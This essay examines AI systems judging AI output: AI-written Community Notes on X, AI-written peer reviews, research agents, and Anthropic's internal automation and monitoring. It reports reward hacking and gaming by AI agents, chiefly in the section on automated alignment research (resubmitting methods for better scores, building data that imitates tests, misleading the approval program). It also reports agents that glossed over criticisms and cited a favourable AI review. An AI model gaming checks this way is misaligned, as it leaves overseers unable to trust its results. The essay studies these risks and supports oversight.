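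Some undecided notes have plenty of ratings, but only from one political side. R Street Institute excludes these and counts 7,040 AI notes that lacked ratings. It estimates that X would display 6,193 of them if people rated them. This estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that the neglected notes are as good as those that received a verdict and that none would split raters along political lines.

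An AI writer that submits its full quota of 500 notes a day needs at least 5,000 ratings a day for every note to have a chance. At R Street Institute's estimate of a minute and a half per rating, that is 125 hours of unpaid work. If all 19 AI accounts active in June reached the full quota, they would need 95,000 ratings a day, more than half of the roughly 165,000 that raters supplied each day in the period R Street Institute studied. The hit-rate requirement makes it unlikely that all of them would reach the quota, but the requirement doesn't adjust to the number of raters available.

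Asking raters to do more makes the shortage worse. In February 2026 X introduced collaborative notes, which Grok drafts and then revises in response to people's suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examined all 19,146 versions of these notes up to May. The revisions made notes more helpful, but only 1.8 per cent of collaborative notes were displayed, compared with 14.1 per cent of ordinary AI notes and 9.0 per cent of human ones. The typical collaborative note had five raters. These raters were more politically polarised than usual, and fewer than half of those who rated the first version came back to rate the second.

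Notes may also arrive too late for most of a viral post's readers. Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond the Crowd* that the first note on a misleading health post took a median of 10.4 hours to appear and another 7.2 hours to get a verdict, which is still fast compared with a journal retraction. The post stays up after a note is attached, though Slaughter and colleagues, cited by Miller and colleagues, found that reposts then fell by 46 per cent.

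### What the filters keep from raters

The Community Writer saves raters time by predicting what they will like. One model, trained on earlier posts and notes, picks posts that are likely to get a displayed note. Two versions of Grok, one specially trained on past Community Notes data, then write drafts. Other models discard drafts that they predict will fail. One of these reads the writer's 100 latest successes and 100 latest failures and rejects drafts that repeat a known mistake.

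In June 2026 the largest stream contained 682,889 posts, of which 116,649 passed the first filter. The models drafted notes for 76,787 posts and submitted notes on 8,981, and X displayed notes on 946. People therefore rated notes on about 12 per cent of the posts for which the models had drafted them.

The filters remove some posts that would have been useful. Before the first filter, this stream included 73.4 per cent of the posts on which X had displayed a note written by people. Afterwards it included 55.8 per cent, so the filter had dropped about a quarter of the posts on which a successful note was possible.

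Raters can't correct a filter's mistake on a draft they never see. If raters once disliked accurate notes of a certain kind, the filters learn to discard such notes, and later raters get no chance to disagree. A model retrained on filtered output similarly moves towards its verifier's judgments, but here the filters first learn those judgments from people.

Human writers can help correct the first filter because they can write about any post, including the kinds it usually drops. If X displays one of these notes, that success becomes training data and can change the filter. The system would lose this correction if people stopped writing. Indicator reports that the number of people writing at least one note a month fell by 8.4 per cent as the programme shrank in 2025, though AI writers only arrived in September of that year. R Street Institute found that human output held steady at 54,000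 to 70,000 notes a month up to March 2026, before AI-written notes made up half of those displayed.

A rule of the system creates another blind spot. X never displays a note confirming that a post is accurate, even if every rater finds it helpful. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, looked at 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok to check in January and February 2026. Where Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4 per cent of the posts true. Volunteers wrote 2,981 notes confirming posts in the sample, none of which X could show. Only 3.3 per cent of the posts carried a displayed note of any kind. (Grok's verdicts are an imperfect guide. In earlier work that Wack and Warren cite, Grok agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9 per cent of the time, about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another.)

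The AI writers choose posts partly based on the same questions, because X treats "is this true?" as a sign that a post may be misleading. If about half of those posts are true, choosing them this way could help explain the most common complaint about AI notes, which is that the post didn't need one. In R Street Institute's data, raters gave this reason for half of their "not helpful" ratings on AI notes, often because the AI had fact-checked a joke.

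### Approval and accuracy

The most serious 2025 warning was about notes that are persuasive but wrong. A system that learns from ratings gets better at whatever raters reward, and neither the bridging formula nor the quota directly measures whether a note is true.

Suppose raters approve 20 per cent of accurate notes, 2 per cent of clumsy errors, and 25 per cent of polished errors, which sound neutral and cite respected sources. A developer then trains the next model to write each kind of note in proportion to its approval. Relative to accurate notes, each round cuts clumsy errors to a tenth of their previous level and increases polished errors by a quarter. After ten rounds, polished errors are about nine times as common relative to accurate notes, and the overall approval rate has risen every round. These numbers are invented, and nobody has shown that raters prefer any class of error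 to the truth, but the example shows that a rating signal can remove most errors while making the rest more common.

In Li and Bakker's study, the advantage of AI notes over human ones came from their sources and tone, not from fewer perceived errors. Raters who liked a note were more likely to credit it with good sources if AI had written it (58.2 per cent against 51.2 for human notes). Raters who objected to a note were less likely to call it argumentative or biased if it was an AI note (15.4 against 22.3 per cent), but about as likely to mark it as incorrect (24.0 against 22.6 per cent).

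The AI notes' apparent advantage in sourcing was at least partly real. A website that grades news outlets gave their sources an average of 3.48 out of 5 for factual reporting, compared with 3.21 for the human notes' sources, but it covered only 58 per cent of the AI notes' links and 38 per cent of the human notes' links. Raters still have to open a link, even one to Reuters, to know whether it supports the note.

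*The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) offers a hint that many raters don't look up the facts. When claims were harder to check, raters complained more often that a note missed key points, but no more often that it was incorrect. The paper's explanation is that the evidence against such claims tends to be incomplete. Raters could also have produced this pattern by noticing obvious gaps in notes but seldom looking up the facts.

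Two studies come closer to measuring accuracy. In one, Wu and colleagues took human-written health notes that raters had found helpful and had AI models judge whether each note cited relevant sources, represented them faithfully and helped the reader. Only 73.19 per cent passed all three checks. They conclude that raters often mistake fluent writing for accuracy. But the notes that failed weren't necessarily false, since a note could fail because its sources were irrelevant or because it didn't help the reader, and the AI models also make errors.

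Miller and colleagues cite a much better result from a 2024 study in *JAMA* by Allen and colleagues, which found that 97 per cent of the notes it examined on Covid-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. However, vaccines are a favourable topic because official sources are plentiful. Both studies also examined notes written before X allowed AI writers, so neither can show whether models trained on ratings have become more accurate or only more convincing.

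### Raters who ask Grok

The ratings are an external signal only if raters form their own views. X doesn't let AI systems rate notes, but a person can consult one before rating. Nobody seems to have directly measured how many people do this, and the public data include each rating but not how the rater arrived at it.

Some raters probably consult AI, though the evidence is indirect. Renault and colleagues, whom Wack and Warren cite, counted 1.56 million English-language requests to Grok and Perplexity to check posts on X between February and September 2025. Grok replies in public, usually within seconds, so a rater may see its verdict without asking. In Wack and Warren's sample, the median note came half an hour after a user first asked Grok about the post. In Li and Bakker's study, 2.6 per cent of the notes written by people cited Grok.

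If Grok misreads a video, writes a note based on the error and then tells a doubtful rater that the note is right, the rater's vote adds little independent information. Bridging wouldn't help, because raters on the left and the right would get the same answer from Grok.

Li and colleagues proposed giving raters AI help. In one version, one model argues against a note, another argues for it, and the rater judges between them. This could direct raters to a misquoted source they would otherwise miss. It would work best with models unrelated to the one that wrote the note, though even those tend to make some of the same mistakes.

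### An audit against facts

An audit could measure the notes' accuracy, which the ratings can't. Specialists would check each claim in a random sample of notes against first-hand evidence, without knowing who wrote the notes or how people had rated them. Checking the displayed notes would show how often readers see a false correction. The sample should also include notes that raters disliked and drafts that the filters discarded, so that the audit can also measure how many accurate notes the system loses.

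An audit would take little time compared with the work that volunteers already do. It would need about 750 displayed notes from AI writers and 750 from people to reliably distinguish an error rate of 3 per cent from one of 6 per cent. Checking them at an hour each would take 1,500 hours. R Street Institute estimates that volunteers spent 43,100 hours rating AI notes in seven months.

X could also use the results to set quotas. For example, two AI writers might each publish 500 notes a day, of which X displays 100 and raters find none unhelpful. One of the first writer's displayed notes is false, compared with ten of the second's. Both have a hit rate of 20 per cent, so the present rules treat them alike. If X counted every false note as five unhelpful ones, the first writer's hit rate would fall to 18.8 per cent and its limit to 428 notes a day. The second writer's hit rate would fall to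 8 per cent and its limit to 36 notes a day.

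## Research produced and judged by AI

Researchers who review a scientific paper, like the raters on X, provide an external signal only if they form their own views. AI models now help write papers and reviews, and some run experiments. AI companies use their current models to build and check the next ones, so the same model can do the research and judge it.

### Reviews at ICLR 2026

Some of the best figures come from ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. In late 2025 the AI researcher Graham Neubig noticed wordy reviews that were full of bullet points and asked for unusual statistical analyses. According to *Major AI conference flooded with peer reviews written fully by AI* (2025), a repost of *Nature*'s report, he offered a reward on X to anyone who could scan every submission and review for AI-written text. The head of Pangram, a company that detects such text, replied the next day.

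Pangram classed 15,899 of the 75,800 reviews (21 per cent) as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half. The papers contained less AI text, with 1 per cent classed as fully AI-generated and 9 per cent as more than half AI text, according to daily.dev's summary of the same report. When Pangram ran its detector on ICLR reviews from 2022, it mistook none of them for fully AI-generated reviews.

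False alarms on purely human writing therefore can't explain the 21 per cent, but reviews that a person drafted and a model rewrote are harder to classify. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compared Pangram's detector with a new one on the reviews of about 600 ICLR 2026 papers.

| Detector | Fully AI-generated | Refined by AI | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram's | 24% | 32% | 44% |
| Sem-Detect | 5% | 61% | 34% |

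Nobody can tell which split is closer to the truth without knowing how people wrote these reviews. The difference matters a lot for independence, because a reviewer who reads the paper, forms a view and asks a model to tidy the wording still contributes a human judgement, while one who submits a chatbot's review doesn't.

ICLR papers had just under four reviews each. If 21 per cent of reviews were AI-generated and these were spread randomly across papers, about 61 per cent of papers with four reviews had at least one AI-generated review, but only 3 per cent had three or more. If the share was 5 per cent, as Sem-Detect estimated, about 19 per cent had at least one. On either estimate, people still supplied most of the judgements on most papers. But the share of AI-generated reviews may be rising. *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026) found that AI text became more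 common in reviews at ICLR and the journal *Nature Communications* between 2022 and 2025.

AI reviews may also be more lenient. Russo Latona and colleagues (2025), cited in *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026), found that AI-assisted reviews raise papers' scores and acceptance rates. This finding covers papers in general, so it doesn't show that AI reviewers favour AI-written ones. The preference for machine-style text in shorter writing is a reason to test whether they do.

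ICLR (2025) responded by making people responsible for whatever their models write. Authors and reviewers must disclose AI use and must not make false or misleading claims, whether or not they used a model. According to *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows*, organisers can punish careless reviewers by rejecting papers those reviewers submitted. ICLR reports in its retrospective that it rejected every paper with confirmed invented references, though authors could appeal. These rules catch careless AI use, but they would not catch a fluent AI review that contains no false statement and misses the paper's main flaw.

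Human reviewers can lose their independence in other ways. During the same review period, someone exploited the conference's review website and released the identities of authors and reviewers for many papers. ICLR then received reports of threats and attempted collusion, and some reviewers felt pressured to change their scores.

### What an extra AI reviewer adds

The AI conference AAAI openly tested AI-written reviews. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that a leading model with web search and coding tools wrote them all in under 24 hours. In a survey with 5,834 responses, authors, reviewers and organisers preferred the AI reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. The model misread some equations and tables, wrote longer reviews than people wanted and struggled to tell serious problems from minor ones.

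Survey respondents found the reviews useful, but the survey can't measure how many errors the reviews missed, because respondents could report only the errors they knew about.

Adding more AI reviewers may help less than adding more people. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) examined the ICLR reviews and generated new AI reviews for 60 of the papers. It found that AI reviews resemble one another and lack the variety of perspectives in human reviews. Several AI reviewers may therefore miss the same flaw, much as AI judges on a panel make the same mistakes.

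Not all disagreement among human reviewers is useful variety, however. NeurIPS, another leading conference, twice gave the same papers to two committees. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues summarise the results in a 2026 paper on AI research agents. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review were repeated.

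Such inconsistent judgement favours anyone who can produce papers cheaply. If a poor paper has a 10 per cent chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 has an 88 per cent chance of at least one acceptance. The developer can then announce it without mentioning the rejections.

### Two papers that their AI reviewers also rejected

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central question from each of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions to an AI agent, a model that plans and carries out long tasks with software tools. The agent couldn't look up the original findings because they weren't online. Each submission's authors then graded the agent's paper. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues chose these judges to get a better verdict than ordinary peer review provides, because the judges had already spent months on the same questions.

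One question was how the "personas" that language models adopt are structured and how far people can control them. The other was how to build a detector that warns when the data a model receives in use differ from the data it was set up for. For each question, the agent (Claude Opus 4.8) had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to rented processors.

The agent did all the engineering without human help, including hundreds of experiments. But the authors gave the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the detector paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. During the project, the agent had a separate copy of the model review its drafts as a conference referee would, and that reviewer caught many of the same faults.

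| Paper | What the human experts caught | What the AI reviewer wrote in its final review |
|---|---|---|
| Personas | The agent had hand-picked the traits it studied | The traits were hand-picked and made the test as easy as possible |
| Personas | One of the measures might be circular | It was unclear how a fixed word list could separate wordiness from topic |
| Personas | The training data were small and poorly justified | With such harmless training data, the main finding was close to true by definition |
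| Detector | A few failed attempts can't show that no method works | Six hand-designed statistics can't establish that |
| Detector | The paper had no original positive contribution | The result largely confirmed what people already believed |

The AI reviewer was too generous, mostly giving a "weak reject" to work that the experts rejected outright. It also listed the most serious problems among many small ones, as the AAAI system tended to do. Still, it never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision.

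The agents didn't act on the central criticisms. They narrowed their claims and added caveats, but neither started over with a new approach, even though both had time and more than half of their model budget left. After one agent's first detectors failed, it wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Another AI tool had recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that recommendation in their final reports.

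The AI reviewer could detect these errors but couldn't get them removed. It would have stopped both papers if its verdict had decided whether they went out. This doesn't show that it is a good judge, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have done equally well. The study still counts against the idea that AI reviewers will approve any paper written by the same model.

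Some internal checks worked better. In five cases, helper agents invented or misreported results. The main agent had instructions to double-check them and found the problem each time. Kirgis and colleagues found no attempt to deceive the reviewers about the data or experiments.

The researchers also repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol and its own software, and saw most of the same failures. The evidence still covers only two research questions. The experts knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own favoured approaches. Some of the study's leaders disclose that they are publicly sceptical of imminent runaway AI progress. Stronger models have appeared since, so the rejections may not predict how current agents would do.

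The method also requires an expert to spend days reviewing each paper closely. Only a few people know a given question well enough to do this, while an agent can produce another paper in a week.

### AI systems that do alignment research

Alignment research aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. Some of this research has clear tests, so it is easier to automate than the questions Kirgis and colleagues chose. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten known problems, such as deception, giving in to a user's false beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests.

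Five agents worked on each problem in parallel. Each proposed a training method, used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes and sent the result to a separate program for scoring. The agents could see each other's results and build on them. They continued for up to 48 hours.

The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement, from the untrained model's result to a perfect one, that the method achieved. The program combined the scores from three to five benchmarks using a geometric mean, which multiplies n scores and takes the nth root. A method that scored 40, 40 and 0 per cent would have an ordinary average of 27 per cent but a geometric mean of zero. This kept agents from ignoring a difficult benchmark.

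The researchers also used a benchmark the agents never saw, to check whether a high score reflected a real improvement. The best-scoring method beat the untrained model on this held-out benchmark for all ten problems. When agents optimised a single benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to others.

But they also used the held-out results to choose which of the leading methods to test further. The cleanest test was therefore Petri, an automated audit that they had not used to select these methods. It puts a model through simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. In the audits, the chosen methods did better than the untrained models on almost every problem and conversation length, and the gains also appeared in larger models.

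That is good evidence of real improvement on these ten problems. Petri is held out from the agents, but it is an automated test from the same research field and may miss the same behaviour that the benchmarks miss.

A later experiment was closer to how a company might use such agents. Claude Sonnet 5 improved the training of an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 per cent for alignment, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8. The agent was trying to raise the score from Petri, so Petri could no longer serve as an independent test.

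In the main experiments, the researchers confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4 per cent). In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score. That can work if scores are noisy. If 150 equally good methods each get a score with a typical random error of 2 points, the best of them will seem about 5 points better than it is. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias in their own best results, each of which was selected from roughly 150 scored methods.

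Other agents built training data that imitated the tests or tried to mislead the program that approved their plans. None of these attempts reached the top three. But the monitor that looked for cheating was also Opus 4.8, so it could have shared the agents' blind spots, and the true rate of cheating may be higher than 2.4 per cent.

The agents also tended to use similar ideas. Of their methods for keeping a model from giving in to users, 98 per cent trained the model on its own better answers, an approach based on well-known earlier work. For power-seeking, 95 per cent of the methods came from one family. Scores still kept rising, so the lack of variety did no visible harm on these benchmarks. But if the common approach had a flaw that the benchmarks couldn't detect, nearly every method would have had it.

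Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 human researchers. The best agent methods beat the best human ideas on all seven problems that people had tackled, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison was uneven because the people couldn't run experiments and revise their ideas. Still, the result suggests that agents can search through many methods efficiently once somebody has built a good test.

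### Anthropic's measure of its own automation

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development is done by its own model, Claude. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the public needs more information about this work. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale from 0 to 5 developed by Epoch AI. At level 4, a model completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share of work at that level rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August, and no measured area had reached full autonomy.

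TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati* reports that a Claude-based agent also did the rating, classifying 15,000 tasks. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work.

The ratings could be wrong in either direction. They rely on internal records such as Slack messages, which may show an agent's work in detail but leave out a conversation where two people worked out what to do. A model might also underestimate how much a short human correction contributed. If the same model rated every month in the same way, a steady bias would affect the 26 per cent figure more than the upward trend. Anthropic could measure the bias by having outsiders rate a random sample of the tasks without seeing Claude's answers.

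Automated systems do most of the monitoring of these agents too. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August. Each week, software flagged roughly 100,000 records of their activity for further automated review, which passed about 50 of them, or one in 2,000, to staff.

METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied the related question of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It examined internal data and interviewed staff for about 11 weeks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, by METR's main measurement, benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR thinks AI caused most of the acceleration.

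This doesn't confirm the 26 per cent, since a model can lead many tasks without speeding up the whole company much, but the two accounts are compatible. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic staff told METR the company's research advances mainly with AI assistance rather than through fully autonomous work.

In informal polls, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR rightly treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into them and because one person's gain isn't the same as a gain for the whole company. METR's benchmark measurement has a weakness too. It covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement.

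Several facts suggest that METR's judgement was independent. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR accepts no payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it model access and free usage. It concluded that Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration. In a separate review of that report's section on automated research (METR, 2026), it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that METR's own team hadn't expected such a large acceleration.

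But other people can't check most of this work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing the details would help other companies speed up. That may be a good reason, but the public must then rely on one group's reading of evidence that, by METR's account, had several plausible interpretations.

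### Claims that only a future system can test

Researchers can test a claim about a small model's behaviour the same afternoon, but they can't directly test a claim that a training method will keep a much more capable future model honest until that model exists. Some failures might appear only after people have given the model real work and authority. If the claim turns out to be false, research that relied on it in the meantime may also be wrong.

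In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith considers this one of the main difficulties. He separates empirical research, in which experiments show whether an idea works, from conceptual research, such as arguments about how a system more capable than its overseers would behave. Judging conceptual work depends much more on whether people find the arguments convincing. He also worries that AI systems might deliberately undermine the research, and that companies might not leave enough time for it.

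Carlsmith nonetheless thinks there is a real chance of success. He proposes automating empirical research first, because experiments make errors easier to find, and then using the results to make progress on the conceptual questions. This order makes sense if the early work produces better ways of checking arguments, but it helps much less if the work only produces more arguments.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues are more pessimistic in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). They argue that automated research could fail even if it seems to find a solution and no AI system tries to sabotage it. For example, an agent's research might appear to show that the next model is safe but contain a mistake that neither people nor other agents notice. The company would then release the model with false confidence. Agreement between many studies wouldn't help much if copies of the same model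 had written them all and made the same mistake.

Research on making models more capable gets clearer feedback than alignment research. A reader commenting on LessWrong's copy of Carlsmith's essay points out that a company can judge its progress in capabilities by measures such as revenue, while alignment depends on human judgement that may be faulty. Researchers can also retry a failed attempt to make a model more capable, but a serious alignment failure might leave no one able to try again. The reader concludes that capability research may be easier to automate, however much effort people put into alignment.

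The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, a rate of nine a year. If each model helped to build the next, a mistake that took a year to show would by then have passed through nine training cycles. Nobody has measured whether such mistakes grow or fade from one model to the next.

Some researchers are more optimistic about how much depends on late feedback. *Automated AI R and D and AI alignment* suggests that many tasks in alignment research are ordinary engineering, such as debugging code and finding good training data. Chen and colleagues likewise expect automation to be practical soon for failures that researchers already know how to measure. Their agents' results support this, and each problem solved this way would leave researchers more time for the rest.

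The two sides disagree mainly about how much of the danger comes from problems that already have tests. Chen and colleagues accept that agents have nothing to optimise when a failure is unknown or too rare for anyone to have built a benchmark for it. They also expect some failures to appear only in tasks that last for days, which would make alignment research slower than capability research. The case for automating work on measurable problems is strong, but success there is weak evidence of progress on problems that nobody can measure yet.

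### Checks that don't have to wait

AI models have become good at repeating experiments when they have the code and data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can rerun the code behind a published paper and confirm its results. AI systems' success rate rose from about 20 per cent in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. If journals and conferences used such systems routinely, they could catch many calculation errors and results that nobody can reproduce.

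Rerunning the same code doesn't reveal a badly designed experiment. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study supplied a script that reproduced every result in their two papers, but the experts rejected both because the agents had chosen poor data and drawn unjustified conclusions. To catch such errors, somebody has to repeat the study with different data or a different method. Chen and colleagues did part of this when they tested their agents' methods on larger models.

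Recording a prediction before the result is known prevents another error, inventing an explanation afterwards and presenting it as the original theory. Chen and colleagues required each agent to write a short paper on its method before training began, and a program locked the text before any scores came in. Kirgis and colleagues also recorded their own expectations, with twelve collaborators making forecasts before seeing any results. Their median forecast was a 30 per cent chance that a paper would reach at least a weak acceptance. Most correctly expected the agents to take shortcuts, but nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

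Predictions can also give early evidence about claims about future systems. Chen and colleagues suggest training a forecaster to predict the failures of each new generation of models from what researchers knew about the previous one. Suppose a safety theory makes 20 predictions about the next model, each with 90 per cent confidence, and 14 come true. If the confidence was justified and the predictions were independent, a result that bad would happen only about 1 per cent of the time. Developers would have reason to distrust the theory within months. A good record would be less conclusive, because a theory could predict the next few models correctly and still fail for a much more capable one.

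To test a reviewer with seeded errors, an organiser puts known mistakes into some papers or programs, mixes these with sound ones, and counts how many of each the reviewer rejects. The following invented example shows why the sound papers are essential.

| Reviewer | Flawed papers rejected | Sound papers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| A | 45 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| B | 35 of 50 | 5 of 50 |

Reviewer A catches more of the planted errors but also rejects most of the good work. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell whether their AI reviewers were more like A or B, because their test included no good papers. Adding a few strong human papers, in the same format and without the authors' names, would have helped answer that.

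Seeded errors can also give a rough estimate of how many real errors remain. If a reviewer finds 40 of 50 seeded errors, its detection rate is 80 per cent. If it also finds 24 real errors in the same papers, they probably contained about 30, and it missed six. But this assumes that real errors are as easy to find as seeded ones. If the reviewer catches only 40 per cent of real errors, the papers contained about 60, and it missed 36.

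The choice of errors therefore matters more than the number. A model asked to plant mistakes will probably plant ones that similar models can recognise. Better examples would come from real papers whose errors people found later, as long as the reviewing model hadn't seen the corrections in training. Researchers have also begun building tests for deliberate sabotage, including a benchmark of research code by Gan and colleagues (2026) that Chen and colleagues cite. Developers who train reviewing models on such a set will need new errors to test whether the models have improved or have only learned that set.

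## When the people who check come to rely on AI

The experts who judge papers, the volunteers who rate notes and the editors who repair articles mostly learned their subjects outside the loop. If people increasingly learn from AI systems, and AI systems keep learning from people, fewer checkers will know anything they didn't learn from within the loop, which would weaken the signal that corrects it.

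### Errors that pass between people and AI

Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, model this on the scale of a whole society. P is the average error in what people believe, and A is the error in AI output. In each round,

next P = (1 − v) × [s × (1 − m) × P + m × (1 − f) × A]

next A = h × A + (1 − h) × P

People get a share m of their information from AI and the rest from each other. Errors grow by a factor s as people repeat and reshare them. A filter removes a share f of the AI's errors before anyone sees them, and verification and forgetting together remove a share v of the errors that reach people. When the AI retrains, a share h of its error carries over from its older data, and the rest comes from what people now believe.

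Errors die out if

(1 − v) × [s × (1 − m) + m × (1 − f)] < 1

The share of old data, h, doesn't appear in this condition. Retraining on more old data changes how fast errors grow or shrink but not which of the two happens.

Suppose sharing multiplies errors by 1.3 and AI supplies 30 per cent of people's information, unfiltered. The bracket is then 1.3 × 0.7 + 0.3 = 1.21, so verification has to remove more than 17.4 per cent of errors per round. If P and A both start at 10 and verification removes 25 per cent, the people's error falls to 0.75 × 12.1 = 9.1 after one round. If verification removes only 15 per cent, it rises to 10.3. With h at one half, errors eventually halve about every 11 rounds at 25 per cent removal and double about every 37 rounds at 15 per cent. A filter that removed 12 per cent of the AI's errors would stop the growth at 15 per cent.

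The formula fits poorly with the paper's warnings, because errors grow only if s × (1 − v) exceeds 1, which means people would already be spreading errors faster than they removed them without any AI. If verification stays the same, more AI makes this society more stable, because the AI's errors reach each person once while s amplifies human gossip. In the example, the verification threshold drops from 23.1 per cent with no AI to 10.7 per cent when AI supplies 60 per cent of information.

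In this model, AI can destabilise a healthy society only by making people check less. Bos and Bosi add that effect later in the paper, where each person chooses how much effort to put into checking. Effort rises when neighbours also check, and falls when AI content is more common or less accurate. In their example, a society without AI that removed 25 per cent of errors would be stable. If AI supplied 30 per cent of its information and, as a result, people removed only 15 per cent of errors, errors would start to grow.

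The fall in checking is an assumption, though. Bos and Bosi include it in their equations because they expect a polluted environment to make checking slower and less rewarding. That is plausible, but people who keep finding mistakes in AI answers might also become more suspicious and check more. Nobody has measured v, s or the effect of AI on either. The equations are also an approximation that holds only while beliefs are close to the truth, so they can show when errors start to grow but not where the growth would end.

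Two of the paper's other results depend less on these numbers. Groups whose members mostly listen to one another hold on to errors longer, even in a society that is stable overall. When a few large platforms supply most of what people read, filtering those platforms removes more error than spreading the same effort evenly.

### Why people might stop learning

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) offers a reason why people would put in less effort. Its theory separates general knowledge, such as how a disease works, from knowledge of a particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. A good decision needs both, and people usually acquire both through the same effort. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug fixes her own system, and if she writes up the solution, she helps strangers too.

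But she does the work mainly for her own system. If an AI agent fixes it for her, she has less reason to investigate, and she never publishes the write-up. Her decision is sensible and leaves her better off, but everyone else loses a contribution she was never paid to make.

General knowledge also goes out of date as the world changes. The model measures the stock of it as a precision (one divided by the variance of the community's estimate), and

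1 / next stock = 1 / (stock + new learning) + change in the world

If the stock is 4, new learning is 1 and the change is 0.05 per period, the right side is 1/5 + 0.05 = 0.25, so the stock stays at 4. If new learning then falls to 0.5 and stays there, the stock shrinks but levels off at about 2.9.

A real collapse also requires people to learn less because there is less general knowledge to build on. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the state with no general knowledge is stable only if effort responds very strongly to its payoff. Near that state, a 10 per cent drop in the payoff would have to cut effort by more than a third. If effort is that responsive and AI advice is accurate enough, the healthy state disappears and general knowledge falls to zero from any starting point. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary of the work, adds that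 where training is mandatory, as in some professions, AI erodes collective knowledge but doesn't eliminate it.

This is a theory, with no estimate of how responsive effort is. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) raises that as one of five objections. It also criticises the theory for dividing knowledge into two fixed kinds, assuming that AI can't produce general knowledge, overlooking many earlier alarms about new technology that came to nothing, and proposing a remedy that it considers politically infeasible. The remedy is a temporary moratorium on AI agents until public knowledge recovers, followed by a permanent cap on how accurate their advice may be.

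The objection about general knowledge is already partly right, since AI systems have proved new theorems. Acemoglu and colleagues consider AI that produces its own data. They find that some general knowledge then survives the collapse, but that their main conclusions still hold as long as such data can't fully replace human learning. Such data might eventually replace it in mathematics, but it is harder to see how an AI system would learn about a new crop disease if nobody examined the plants. The earlier false alarms about calculators and printing presses are weaker evidence, because those inventions didn't reduce anyone's reason to write down what they had found.

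Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that each generation in the model consists of identical people who make one choice and leave. She argues that the stability results would change if generations overlapped, as real ones do. Older people can preserve skills that the young have no immediate reason to learn. They would help less with whatever changed after they stopped learning, which is the knowledge that decays in the model.

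*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, studies an AI system that pools a population's beliefs and feeds the result back. If the system updates too quickly, no range of training weights reliably improves what people learn across many different situations. Slower updating makes reliable improvement possible, and several systems that each specialise in a topic or a community do better than one that serves everyone. These results are also theoretical, but they give another reason to expect more trouble from AI search than from retraining.

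### The study behind the October headlines

In early October 2026 the phrase "knowledge collapse" reached the general press, with headlines such as *AI chatbots are slowly choking humanity* (Cawley, 2026). The coverage was about a different study, *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025), which measured how varied chatbots' answers are.

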